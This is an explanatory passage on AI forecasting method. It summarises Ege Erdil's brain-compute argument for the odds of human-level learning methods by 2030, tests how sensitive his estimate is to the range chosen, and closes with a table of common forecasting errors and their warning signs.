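Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that forecasters should reason from first principles about how hard a task is when AI can't do it at all. He accepts that trends are usually the better guide for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level.

Erdil's main evidence is a series of forecasts that treated future AI as a better version of the current kind. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading researcher, listed AI's important abilities without mentioning programming, mathematics or answering questions. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He took the 20% of work that language models could affect, assumed that automating 23% of it would be profitable, and multiplied by a cost saving of about 15%. Erdil calls this a reasonable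 estimate for improved language models, but thinks it leaves out all the new abilities AI will gain.

His own method starts from the human brain, which he takes to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over the billion seconds or so before a person turns 30, that comes to 10²⁴ operations, and developers have trained models with more than that since about 2023. He infers that what they lack is a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, using at most 10⁴⁵ operations. By his estimate, developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total and would use about a thousand times more by 2030. If the amount needed to find the method is equally likely to be any power of ten from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵, the chance of finding it by then is

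3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

The result depends heavily on the range. Starting from 10²⁶ lowers the result from 20% to 16%, and a ceiling of 10⁴⁰ raises it to 30%. Erdil also relies on a trend, because he gets the thousandfold increase by extrapolating computing budgets. His argument is an attempt at step 4, estimating the level needed when no model is near it, and it complements extrapolation more than it replaces it.

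First-principles reasoning also has a mixed record. Pierce and Bar-Hillel both reasoned from what they thought a task required, and both underestimated what machines could do without it. In 2020, Cotra published a much more detailed estimate based on the brain, with a median date of 2052, and moved that date to 2040 two years later. Erdil correctly expected AI to become capable of scientific reasoning earlier than economists thought, because evolution has had little time to make people efficient at it, and AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit that well. The method seems better for judging which abilities will come early than for estimating the year.

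### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A vague threshold | Careful people score the same outcome differently | Brundage's Atari forecasts, with or without extra computing power |
| A rate from one convenient period | Moving the starting year by one changes the date by years | In chess, starting from 1985 instead of 1984 moves the crossing from 1999 to 2002 |
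| A level chosen because it is a round number | Nobody can say what changes there | A time horizon of exactly one year |
| Following only one kind of system | A rival system is already well ahead of the trend line | Deep Thought in 1990 |
| Forecasting a distance instead of a date | The date recedes as the years pass | The mathematician I. J. Good expected a machine far cleverer than people in 1978, then around 1994, as Muehlhauser (2016) recounts |
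| An opinion formed on the spot | Rewording the question changes the answer | 2061 for every task, 2138 for every occupation |
| Reacting to news | The date jumps after a result that only confirmed the trend | Metaculus' date for general AI fell sharply in April 2022, after a Google model followed the known scaling laws |
| Treating an ability as an effect | The forecast has the same date for the benchmark and the jobs | Hinton on radiologists |
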